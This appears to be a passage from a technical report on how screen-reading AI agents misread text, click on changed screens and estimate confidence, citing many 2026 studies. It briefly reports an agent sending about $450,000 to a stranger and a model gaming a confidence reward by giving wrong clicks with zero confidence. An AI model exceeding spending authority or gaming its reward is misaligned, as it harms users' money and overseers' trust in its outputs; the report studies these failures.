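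*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) tested PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a model for reading documents, on ordinary text and on text with shuffled characters. At full resolution, the model was 3.6 percentage points less accurate on the shuffled text. At about a third of that resolution, the gap was 31 points.

The same habit can make a model misread legible text. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". Another test changes one character in two or three words on each page of a document. *MonkeyOCRv2* reports that nine document-reading models reproduced only 3% to 18% of the altered words.

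Older text-recognition programs seem less prone to this. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. All five vision-language models they tested strayed further from the displayed text than both traditional programs did.

These experiments used printed pages and mostly small models, so the rates may not apply to a leading computer-use agent. Errors that replace unusual spellings with common ones are still worrying for names and email addresses. If a customer spells her name Jhonson, an agent might "correct" her email address to one that belongs to a customer named Johnson.

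### Digits, currencies, dates and names

The best figures on misread digits come from scanned financial records. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) reports that misread digits caused 36% of the failed attempts by ten agents. The agents most often confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9. Such errors affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. More than a quarter of the wrong numbers differed from the right one in only one digit. Screenshots are usually sharper than scans, so the rate on screens is probably closer to 7% than to 56%, and may be below 7%.

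There seem to be no comparable rates for the other errors that can spoil a payment or a message:

- **Decimal points.** A point may be only a pixel or two wide after the harness shrinks the screenshot. If it disappears, £1,250.00 becomes £125,000. Some countries also write the same sum as 1.250,00, which an agent could take for one and a quarter.
- **Currencies.** An agent can see a dollar sign correctly and still not know whether the price is in US, Canadian or Australian dollars. The answer may be elsewhere on the page, or only in the account settings.
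- **Dates.** 03/04/2027 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Operator's misdated medication reminder could have come from this kind of confusion, a misread digit or a wrong click in a calendar.
- **Truncated names.** A narrow column may show both "Harlow Print (Leeds)" and "Harlow Print (London)" as "Harlow Print (L…". A sharper screenshot won't help, because the rest of the name isn't in the picture.
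- **Autocomplete.** An agent types "Har" in an address field and presses Enter, which accepts whichever contact the program has put first. That may be the person the user last wrote to. The agent has typed correctly and may never have read the full entry.

Some wrong amounts aren't caused by misreading. *Bank-World* (2026) found that four models working in a simulated bank charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, even though they had the relevant information. They deducted the fees from two refunds and then collected them again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09.

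### Asking a model to look again

Reading a screen a second time as a check often repeats the first mistake. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, that turns phone screenshots into lists of elements for an agent. When the model missed or misread an element in one run, it did so again in another run 73% of the time, compared with the 31% expected if the errors were independent. When it misread the same text in both runs, the two wrong readings were identical in 98.9% of cases.

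Some repetition is unsurprising, because the simulated phone always draws a given screen the same way and the model always gave its most likely answer. But errors still recurred 61% of the time when the researchers added randomness to the model's answers, and 78% of the time with a larger model on full-size screenshots.

Asking a different model is a limited check because agents often make the same mistake. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, another agent had given the same wrong number in 62% of cases. On 20 tasks the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote would have approved it. Sun and colleagues report that AI models judging a finished run rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. A second model should therefore read the amount without first seeing the agent's answer.

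A dedicated text-recognition program gives a more independent reading of the screen. *Coati* (2026), which describes a phone agent, tested several on 96 phrases. The agent's vision model matched 91% of the phrases, one recognition program matched 77%, and another matched all of them. Letting such a program overwrite the model's text caused new errors, such as turning "1.3M subscribers" into "3M sul". For a payment, it would be safer for the agent to stop whenever the two disagree.

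### Copying the value instead of reading it

If an account number is available as text, the agent can copy and paste it into the form instead of reading the characters from the screen and typing them. This would have avoided many of Operator's errors with keys and addresses.

Copying a number can also fail. A double-click may select only one group of digits in a number with spaces, and if the copy command fails, the clipboard still holds whatever the user copied last. Text in a scanned invoice can't be copied until a recognition program converts the image to text, and the program may misread it. Copying also doesn't prevent the agent from taking a number from the wrong supplier's row.

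The harness can also get text directly from the page, which can make a large difference. In Xu and Wang's tests, the same agent completed 87.5% of tasks when it received a correct text description of each screen and 43.0% when it relied on a small model's reading of screenshots. Training that model on about 2,000 labelled screenshots raised the success rate from screenshots to 80.9%. On apps that weren't in the training data, the trained model misread less, but the agent's success didn't measurably improve.

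A harness that checks an amount needs to read both the source and the destination. Suppose the agent misreads £1,250.00 on an invoice as £1,280.00 and types 1280.00 into a form. If the harness reads only the form, it will miss the error, because the form contains what the agent meant to type. The harness also needs to extract the amount due from the invoice's text, convert both amounts to numbers and compare them. Reading the form alone can still catch a typing error or text in the wrong field. It complements a structural check of the click target, which confirms that the button is the right one but doesn't check the amount.

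Arithmetic can help catch misread amounts when the invoice is an image. If the agent reads a net price of £1,041.67, tax of £208.33 and a total of £1,280.00, a simple program can detect that at least one figure is wrong, because the first two add up to £1,250.00. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, one common cause of failure was reporting a printed figure that the totals contradicted, so agents can't be relied on to check the arithmetic unprompted.

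Before a payment, the harness can show the user the literal values from the form next to the matching part of the invoice, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. The user should see the full payee name, the account number, the currency, and the date with the month spelled out. People are unlikely to compare a 22-character account number carefully every time, but a program can do that for them.

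### Checking an account number with arithmetic

An IBAN, or International Bank Account Number, contains two check digits that let a program detect many copying errors. Suppose Harlow Print's invoice gives this one:

GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32

The program moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. WEST becomes 32 14 28 29, and GB becomes 16 11. The result is

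3214282912345698765432161182

A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1 when the program divides this number by 97, and this one does. If the agent reads the 8 in "5698" as a 6, the number becomes

3214282912345696765432161182

The remainder is now 95, so the program rejects the IBAN.

The test catches every case in which the agent replaces one digit with another. If the digit is off by *d* and has *k* digits to its right in the long number, the number changes by

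*d* × 10ᵏ

97 is prime and divides neither 10 nor any *d* from 1 to 9, so it can't divide this change, and the remainder must differ. If the agent gets several characters wrong, the result will pass by chance about one time in 97.

The test says nothing about who owns the account. Suppose Harlow Paint, the supplier in the next row, has this IBAN:

GB89 WEST 1234 5612 3456 78

Harlow Paint's account number also leaves a remainder of 1, so if the agent copies it correctly from the wrong row, the program will accept it and Harlow Paint will get the money. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which would help if the form still said Harlow Print, but not if the agent had entered Harlow Paint's name as well. To catch that error, the harness must compare the account number with the one the user has on file for Harlow Print.

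Many important values, such as amounts, dates and email addresses, have no check digits, so a misread one can still be valid. A misread email address may belong to a stranger. Bitcoin addresses do have check digits, so wallet software will reject most misread ones.

### Tests just before a payment

No published experiment appears to test whether an agent working from screenshots has the right recipient and amount just before it sends a message or pays.

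The closest evidence on misread amounts and recipients is probably a test of agents that buy data online. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and compared each payment with the seller's terms. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 tasks and made no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only 36. Models accepted prices above the listed one in 60 of 343 encounters and paid again for data they already had in 52 of 108. Those two traps account for 112 of the 141 times a seller cheated a model. The other 29 came from all the remaining traps combined, including payees with similar names.

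These agents paid through a web protocol and didn't have to read a form on a screen, so the results mainly concern their judgement. An agent that reliably rejects inflated prices could still misread a correct price on a screen.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent cryptocurrency worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The account doesn't show that the agent misread a screen. A spending limit could have stopped the payment whatever the cause. It would also stop an agent that read £1,250.00 as £125,000, but probably not one that read it as £1,280.00.

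## Acting on a screen that has changed

An agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the screen may change before the click arrives. The time between taking the screenshot and acting is called the observation-to-action gap. In the invoice example, a notice that loaded during this gap pushed "Pay all" under the pointer.

Most of the causes are ordinary. A chat program may open a pop-up over a button, which is one of the everyday disturbances that *AgentHijack* (2026) adds to desktop tasks. A new message may arrive in an inbox and move all the others down a row, so that an agent trying to archive a newsletter archives the message above it. A bank's website may log the user out, so that the next click lands on a login page. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) gives the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads after the rest of the page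 and partly covers the area a reader would click.

A person usually sees such a change happen and stops in time, but an agent sees only one screenshot per step. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between screenshots at three to five seconds. The model never sees a message that appears and disappears between screenshots.

Programmers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use", meaning that a program checks something, then acts on it later as if it couldn't have changed. For files, the operating system can often combine the check and the action into one step, but a browser has no general way to freeze a page while an agent chooses an action.

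### The length of the gap

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (April 2026) measured the time between the harness capturing each screenshot and sending the resulting mouse or keyboard event. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the actions on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

The 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, about 4 to 9 seconds, because there were few tasks and the results varied a lot. The figure also comes from one model on one virtual machine. Other setups have similar gaps. Xu cites 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for agents on Android phones, and Jiang and colleagues estimate 10 to 15 seconds for a browser agent.

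Most of the delay between the screenshot and the action is the model's processing time, so a faster model shortens it. Sending several actions at once lengthens the delay for the later ones, and waiting for the user's approval can lengthen it too.

### Changing the screen on purpose

Xu changed the screen during the gap in every trial and counted how often the agent's click landed on something other than its target. When a new window appeared in plain view, Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the wrong thing in 30 of 135 trials, all of them among the 45 in which the window filled the screen. It clicked the wrong thing in all 45 trials in which something else replaced the button, and in all 45 in which the page changed without looking any different.

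Small differences in aim also affected the results. When something replaced the button, GPT-4o misclicked in 57.8% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none, because both models clicked somewhat lower than Claude. Qwen3.6-plus avoided misclicks by chance, without detecting the change.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 browser tasks, nine on pages they had built and five on live websites such as eBay and Amazon. They divided the changes into three classes:

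| What changed | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | An advertisement loads and pushes the item down the page | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | A one-time password lapses before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 tasks. The other three avoided every layout failure because they select a named element of the page instead of a position on the screen. The agent Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every layout test. Selecting a named element doesn't help, however, if the agent finds the right Buy button but the price beside it has changed.

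Some of these failures are mild. On Yahoo Finance, an agent fails if it reports an Apple share price that has changed since it looked, and a person reading the price out over the phone would often fail too.

The two studies show that agents have little protection when a badly timed change to the screen redirects a click. They don't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the changes and, on pages they controlled, the timing. Even a change that redirected every click in testing could be very rare in ordinary use.

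### How often ordinary changes interfere

Suppose that something on the screen changes unexpectedly once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. The chance that a change falls within a particular gap is roughly

gap ÷ average time between changes = 6.51 ÷ 600 ≈ 1.1%

Only some of these changes alter the target. If one in ten does, about one click in 920 is affected. A task with twenty clicks has about a 20% chance of at least one change and a 2% chance of one that alters a target. A longer wait before a click makes a change more likely. If a user takes two minutes to approve a payment and the harness doesn't take a new screenshot, the chance of a change before that click is about 19%.

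The ten minutes is an assumption, but Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, measured how often screens change when nobody interferes. They ran two models on 100 OSWorld tasks, three times each. The screen changed between the screenshot and the action on 17.4% of steps with one model and 17.2% with the other. The area around the target changed for 1.2% and 1.1% of the actions that had a target.

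These screens changed far more often than once every ten minutes. The published times imply that the first model thought for about 16 seconds per step, which would mean one change roughly every minute and a half. It is a coincidence that the 1.2% is close to the 1.1% in the calculation above, which counts changes anywhere on the screen.

Su and colleagues count a target as changed if at least 5% of the patch around it differs. A button that only changes colour could meet that test, so the 1.2% isn't a rate of wrong clicks either. The measure also misses changes elsewhere on the page, such as a new price.

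Another estimate comes from NightWatch, a small model that Su and colleagues built to monitor the screen while the agent works. It cancels an action if the target has gone, changed or been covered. On OSWorld it cancelled 0.03 actions per task, or roughly one step in a thousand. This probably underestimates the share of affected clicks, because NightWatch also interrupted the agent's thinking about once every two tasks, mostly when a dialog, an error or a new page appeared, and some of those interruptions would have prevented a bad click. The true rate on these tasks is probably between one in a thousand and one in eighty.

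OSWorld tasks have few interruptions, since nobody sends chat messages to a benchmark's virtual machine. Su and colleagues also used 49 tasks from Li and Shi's benchmark of changing web pages, which include live dashboards, rotating advertisements and games. When NightWatch ran on these tasks without its check just before the action, the target area changed before 15.9% of targeted actions. The screen of a working person's computer probably changes more often than OSWorld's and less often than these pages, but there seems to be no published measurement.

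Everyday disturbances can also make agents less safe. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 207 tasks with 42 kinds of ordinary interference. Timing disturbances, such as delays and incoming calls, reduced task success by 35.3% in relative terms, while changes in appearance reduced it by 16.0%. Across all kinds of interference, the share of runs without an unsafe action or consequence fell for every agent, including from 98.6% to 78.6% for the Claude agent.

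Not all of those disturbances happened between a screenshot and a click. Wu and colleagues also added interference to every disturbed run, so their results show how much harm interference does when it occurs, but not how often it occurs.

### Checking the screen just before the click

The obvious remedy is to look again at the last moment. Xu's version works like this:

1. The harness takes a fresh screenshot just before it sends the click.
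2. It compares the area around the target, a square of 160 by 160 pixels, in the old and new screenshots. The similarity score is 1 for identical squares, and a score below 0.92 stops the click.
3. It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels are noticeably different.
4. It compares the lists of open windows and stops the click if there is a new one with a word such as "warning" or "alert" in its title.
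5. If none of these comparisons stops the click, the harness sends it. Otherwise it aborts the action, and the agent can look at the new screenshot and decide again.

Comparing screenshots caught all 180 visible changes in Xu's tests with Claude and took less than 0.1 seconds per action. It caught just one of the 45 changes that left no visible trace, and only because an unrelated browser animation set it off. To detect such changes reliably, the harness would need information from the page itself, for instance by querying the browser for the element under the pointer.

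Xu found no false alarms in 30 trials without interference, but with so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 10%. The limit for the whole screen is also strict. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.2% of the area is a square about 64 pixels wide, smaller than most notifications.

When Su and colleagues tested the method independently, it was slower and less useful. It added 1.4 seconds per checked click and aborted 3.5 clicks per 100 steps on OSWorld. Since only about 1% of targets changed, most of those aborts were probably unnecessary. The success rate was 67.3% with the check and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

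The check seemed to make the agents perform worse on the changing web pages. Their success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with the other. Su and colleagues attribute this mainly to harmless updates, since a pixel comparison can't distinguish a refreshed dashboard from a button that has moved.

NightWatch tries to make that distinction by answering set questions about the screen, such as whether the target is still in the same place. On the same pages, it raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2% with the first model and left it at 34.7% with the second. The gain is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that agents complete more tasks. The effect on targets is clearer. With the full system, 3.6% of targets changed before the action, compared with 15.9% without the final check.

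Jiang and colleagues built a check that uses the browser's record of changes to a page's elements, text and layout instead of pictures. The browser keeps this record while the model generates its next action. If anything has changed by the time the action is due, the harness aborts it and alerts the user. With the check, an agent that had failed all 14 of the researchers' tests made none of the errors in ten runs of each test, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference.

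That result measures errors avoided, not tasks completed. If a share price updates every few seconds and the agent needs ten seconds to think, the check could stop the agent every time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can also cause unnecessary pauses.

Even with this check, the page can change in the short gap between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds. If the page changed once every ten minutes, a change would fall in the gap on about one click in 4,600. When they deliberately tried to make this happen, they succeeded two or three times in a thousand.

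### When looking again takes too long

After an aborted click, the agent usually takes a new screenshot and thinks again, which opens another gap. This works if the page changes once and then stays still. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared it with two alternatives, keeping the original action and updating only the part that had gone out of date. They ran each test 100 times with Qwen3.8-27B:

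| What happened on the screen | Kept the action | Ran the model again | Updated the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login code changed once, after 2 seconds | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A banner pushed a button down after 2 seconds | 0 | Not reported | 100 |
| A balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A balloon drifted at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the slower balloon test, the original click would have hit, but running the model again added enough delay that every attempt missed. A harness that reruns the model after every small movement can therefore cause misses that the original click would have avoided.

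Updating the click is safe only if the action itself is still right, even though it looks like the best choice in this table. In another of Chen and Wang's tests, a signal to buy turned into a signal to sell, and the agent had to make a new decision. It would also have to do so if a ticket's price had risen above the user's limit. Chen and Wang also wrote their update rules for particular tasks. A general tool would have to find the button again on the new screen and could misclick.

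For a payment, starting again is usually the better choice. A payment form is unlikely to keep moving, and a few seconds' delay does much less harm than paying the wrong supplier.

Sometimes a screen changes too quickly for an agent to make even one ordinary decision. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which prompts disappeared after 0.65 seconds. The agent pressed the right key in time in 21 of 42 trials. When the same model prepared a response to each possible prompt in advance and only had to recognise which one appeared, it succeeded in 33 and never pressed a wrong key. This method works only when someone can list the possible prompts beforehand.

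If an agent is too slow to submit a one-time password, it can request another, but that one may also expire before the agent submits it. Jiang and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps retrying may never finish, or may repeatedly lock itself out. With a limit on retries, the agent would at least hand the login back to the user before that happens.

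## Measuring confidence, zooming in and declining to click

An agent that keeps failing can hand the step back to the user. It could also decline to click when it is likely to miss, and instead ask someone or pass the decision to another model. Researchers call this abstention. To support it, the harness needs a confidence value for each click and a rule for how much confidence is enough.

### When a question is worth its cost

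If a click has a probability *e* of being wrong and a wrong click would lose the user an amount *L*, the agent should ask when

*e* × *L* > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is 98% confident in the click that places a $200 order, a wrong click would lose the user the whole sum, and an interruption takes $1 worth of the user's time. The expected loss from clicking is 0.02 × $200 = $4, which is more than $1, so the agent should ask. The same confidence is more than enough for a scroll, because even if a wrong scroll wastes five cents' worth of time, the expected loss is a tenth of a cent.

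The highest acceptable chance of error is the cost of asking divided by the possible loss. For the $200 order this is 0.5%, so the agent should proceed without asking only if it is at least 99.5% confident.

This assumes the user catches every wrong click. If the user catches only a share *c*, the left side becomes *e* × *L* × *c*. At 98% confidence, asking about the $200 order is still worthwhile if the user catches more than one wrong click in four. For a $60 order, a user who catches three in four would save 90 cents per question on average, less than the question costs.

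The loss also depends on whether a missed click lands on blank space or another button. A complete calculation would multiply the probability of hitting each nearby element by the loss from hitting it, then add up the results. The methods below instead treat all misses alike.

The rule requires *calibrated* confidence, meaning that clicks with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. Many methods only rank clicks, giving correct ones higher values than wrong ones. A ranking is enough to find the most doubtful tenth of an agent's clicks, but not to work out whether the expected loss on an order is $4 or 40 cents.

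### Samples, digits and statements

One way for a harness to measure confidence is to ask the model for the same click several times, with some randomness in its answers, and measure how far apart the answers land. Ten answers on "Pay" suggest more confidence than seven on "Pay" and three on "Pay all". This works without access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one.

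The probabilities a model computes as it writes the coordinates can also indicate its confidence. Many models write a coordinate such as 840 as three separate digits and assign a probability to every possible digit at each position. Reading these probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but a company that sells access to its model may not reveal them.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Any model can answer, but the answer is generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

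Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, compared these sources on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark of small targets in professional software. They measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct click gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of confidence | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
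|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Spread of ten samples | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Coordinate digits, equally weighted | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| Coordinate digits, weighted by place | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The models' own ratings were worse than guessing. The digits did best, at about a tenth of the cost of sampling.

### Why the hundreds digit matters most

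The last row of the table is the paper's own method, place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE), which is designed for models that give positions on a fixed scale, such as a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. If such a model splits its probability between 502 and 508 for the horizontal position, the two points are about 15 pixels apart on a screen 2,560 pixels wide and probably fall on the same button. If it splits its probability between 502 and 602, they are 256 pixels apart, more than the width of the Pay button in the invoice example.

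PACE measures the doubt about each digit with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each candidate digit. *H* is 0 when the model is certain, and about 2.30 when all ten digits are equally likely. PACE then takes a weighted average. For a single three-digit coordinate, this is

doubt = (100 × *H*_hundreds + 10 × *H*_tens + *H*_units) ÷ 111

The full method includes both coordinates and reverses the sign, so that a higher value means more confidence. Li and colleagues illustrate it with two clicks by EvoCUA-8B in Stata, a statistics program. The tens values below follow from their published averages:

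| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Doubt about the tens digit | 1.75 | 0.43 |
| Doubt about the units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Plain average | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Weighted by place | 0.35 | 1.90 |

The plain average makes the correct click look more doubtful than the wrong one. In the correct click, the model was almost completely uncertain about the units digit, but the candidates were only one pixel apart, whereas the candidates for the hundreds digit in the wrong click were 100 pixels apart. When the researchers asked the model whether each click was correct, it gave a probability of 0.98 both times.

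Place weighting is a rough substitute for distance. The positions 799 and 800 are adjacent but differ in every digit. On the invoice page, Pay is at 850 on the vertical scale and "Pay all" is at about 794, so doubt between them appears in the hundreds digit. If both buttons were 20 units lower, at 870 and 814, the same doubt would appear in the tens digit and get a tenth of the weight. The paper's results also show this weakness. Among EvoCUA-8B's clicks that shared a hundreds cell with the centre of the target, doubt about the tens digit distinguished correct clicks from incorrect ones better than doubt about the hundreds digit (0.812 against 0.746).

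The weighting adds only about 0.02 to the average AUROC. Most of the advantage over sampling comes from reading the coordinate digits at all. A harness that declined the less confident half of EvoCUA-8B's clicks would prevent 78.6% of the wrong ones, and 81% of the clicks it carried out would be right.

### SafeGround: setting a limit on errors

PACE ranks clicks but doesn't say where to draw the line. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, set a threshold from a chosen error limit. Their system works with any model that can give varied answers:

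1. The model locates the target ten times, with randomness switched on. In the experiments, the click was one of these ten answers, drawn at random.
2. The system divides the screen into small squares and counts the answers in each. It ignores squares with no more than 30% as many answers as the fullest one, and joins neighbouring squares into regions.
3. It scores each region by the average share of the ten answers per square, and combines the scores into a single measure of doubt.
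4. If the doubt is at or below a threshold, the agent clicks. Otherwise it declines, or passes the case to a stronger model.

The measure of doubt has three parts. With *S*₁ and *S*₂ as the two highest region scores, and *p* as each region's share of the total score, they are:

- **Ambiguity**, 1 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂) ÷ *S*₁, which is high when two regions are nearly tied.
- **Dispersion**, the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
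- **Lack of concentration**, 1 − Σ *p*².

The total is 0.2 × ambiguity + 0.2 × dispersion + 0.6 × lack of concentration. If seven answers fall in one square on "Pay" and three in one square on "Pay all", ambiguity is 0.43, dispersion is 0.88 and lack of concentration is 0.42, for a total of 0.51. If all ten answers fall in the same square, the total is 0.02.

The total can understate uncertainty when the answers split eight to two. Two is less than 30% of eight, so the system ignores the smaller group and the total is only 0.04. The click looks almost certain, yet it has a one-in-five chance of hitting "Pay all". The total can also overstate uncertainty. Ten answers scattered over one wide button, in squares that don't touch, would give a total of 0.94 even though all ten are right.

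The researchers choose the threshold using a calibration set, a group of screenshots with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the clicks it would accept, *n*, and how many of those are wrong, *X*. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which *X* or fewer errors in *n* clicks would still have a 5% chance of occurring. With 5 errors in 100 accepted clicks, the bound is about 10.2%. They then pick the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit, so that the agent makes as many clicks as possible itself.

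The stated guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, the share of accepted clicks that are wrong will not exceed the limit. This assumes that future clicks are exchangeable with the calibration ones, which in practice means the same model working on the same mix of screens and instructions. The guarantee covers accepted clicks as a group rather than each type of click. If 90% of them are on large buttons with a 2% error rate and 10% are on tiny icons with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, and the agent would meet a 5% limit despite being unreliable on the icons.

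The proof also has a gap, because it assumes one threshold fixed in advance, while the algorithm tries every threshold and keeps the highest that passes. With so many attempts, one may pass by luck, so the true probability could be below 95%. Correcting for the number of thresholds tried would close the gap. The practical effect may be small, since average error rates stayed below the limit in tests with 100 random splits of the data.

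Wang and colleagues tested six open models on ScreenSpot-Pro, with a fifth of the items for calibration, and passed doubtful cases to Gemini 3 Pro. These are the results for four of them at the strictest limit in their table, 34%:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with SafeGround |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 53.7% |
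| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | Limit not attainable |

Gemini alone scored 53.3%. Holo1.5 and Gemini did better together than either alone, so they must have missed different targets. Gemini may have been at a disadvantage because the prompt required pixel coordinates and Google's models normally use a 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

A limit of 34% still allows a third of accepted clicks to be wrong, and it doesn't apply to the cases passed to Gemini. The best combination in the table missed 41% of all targets. Meeting a stricter limit requires a better model and more calibration data. To support the 0.5% limit for the $200 order, the calibration set would need at least 598 accepted clicks with no errors, but the set in this experiment had about 316 items in total. A model that misses 7% of these targets, as GPT-6 Astra does, could meet much stricter limits than these six, but Wang and colleagues did not test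 one.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Since untrained models rate their own clicks badly, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to do it better. Their system, HyperClick, writes a position followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, the model produces eight answers for each item, and the answers that earn above-average rewards become more likely. An answer earns one point for the right format, one for hitting the target, and up to one more for its stated confidence:

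reward for confidence = 1 − (stated confidence − target confidence)²

The target confidence is 0 for a miss. For a hit, it is 1 at the centre of the element and falls towards the edges along a bell curve. The Pay button is 120 pixels wide and 32 high in the half-size screenshot. A click 30 pixels to the left or right of its centre, a quarter of the button's width, has a target confidence of 0.61, and a click just inside a corner has about 0.02.

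The software would treat the corner click and the central click the same way, so this number isn't the probability of pressing the right button. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the number as a measure of click quality. An agent that used it in the cost rule would ask many needless questions about clicks near button edges.

The confidence reward is also easy to exploit on its own. A model trained without the other two rewards learned to give wrong positions with a confidence of 0, which earns the full reward, and its accuracy fell to 2.1%.

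With all three rewards, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 93.7%, compared with 92.3% without the reward for confidence. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.249 for the larger HyperClick model and between 0.481 and 0.631 for three untrained baselines. This is a large improvement, but an average error of 25 percentage points is still far too large for a rule that depends on the difference between 98% and 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues recommend HyperClick for abstention but report no test of how many wrong clicks it would prevent.

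### A good method for one model may fail on another

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested whether developers can safely rely on published comparisons to choose among these methods. Their benchmark, ARGUS, applies 27 methods to four open models on four sets of screenshots. They ranked the methods by AUROC for each of the 16 combinations of model and screenshot set, then measured how well the rankings correlated. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

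| What changed | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The screenshots, with the same open model | 0.79 |
| The open model, with the same screenshots | 0.69 |
| From an open model to a commercial one | 0.08 |

The commercial models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only eight of the methods work without access to a model's internals, so the last comparison uses those eight. The open models' rankings still agreed fairly well on the same eight methods (0.62), so the shorter list doesn't explain the low figure. For individual pairs of one open and one commercial model, the correlation ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. A developer who chose the method that worked best on an open model could end up with one of the worst for a commercial model.

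Results can also differ sharply between open models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, agreement among five samples gave an AUROC of 0.81 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B but 0.505, about chance, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The most dependable methods for open models trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. The best of these methods scored about 0.88 for every model on the same benchmark. Companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide the hidden states.

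Stated confidence was weak for the open models but came first in six of the 12 combinations of commercial model and screenshot set. It scored 0.966 for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2 but 0.478 for Claude on OSWorld-G. Gemini's score may be high because many of its misses were gross errors that were easy to flag. In the benchmark's test, which allowed one attempt and no tools, Gemini hit only 44.7% of the ScreenSpot-v2 targets, while a small open model hit 88.3%.

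Kumar and colleagues also tried to express uncertainty as a distance, by drawing a disc around each click that should contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a disc of fixed size needed a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels, depending on the open model. A disc that large covers much of the screen, so it can't help distinguish "Pay" from "Pay all". The researchers advise developers to retest methods whenever they change the model or their access to it.

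### Zooming in before the click

A doubtful click doesn't always need a question to the user, because a closer look may settle it. To zoom, the harness crops the screenshot around the model's first guess, enlarges the crop, asks the model to find the target again, and converts the answer back to a position on the full screen:

screen position = corner of the crop + answer ÷ enlargement

Suppose the harness crops the invoice screen around the small "paid in full" checkbox. The crop's top-left corner is at (1300, 1000), and the harness enlarges it by a factor of two. If the model answers (500, 300), the click goes to (1300 + 250, 1000 + 150), or (1550, 1150). In the half-size screenshot, an estimate 5 pixels off missed the checkbox. In the enlarged crop, the same error is 2.5 pixels on the real screen, within the 8 pixels that a click can be off and still hit.

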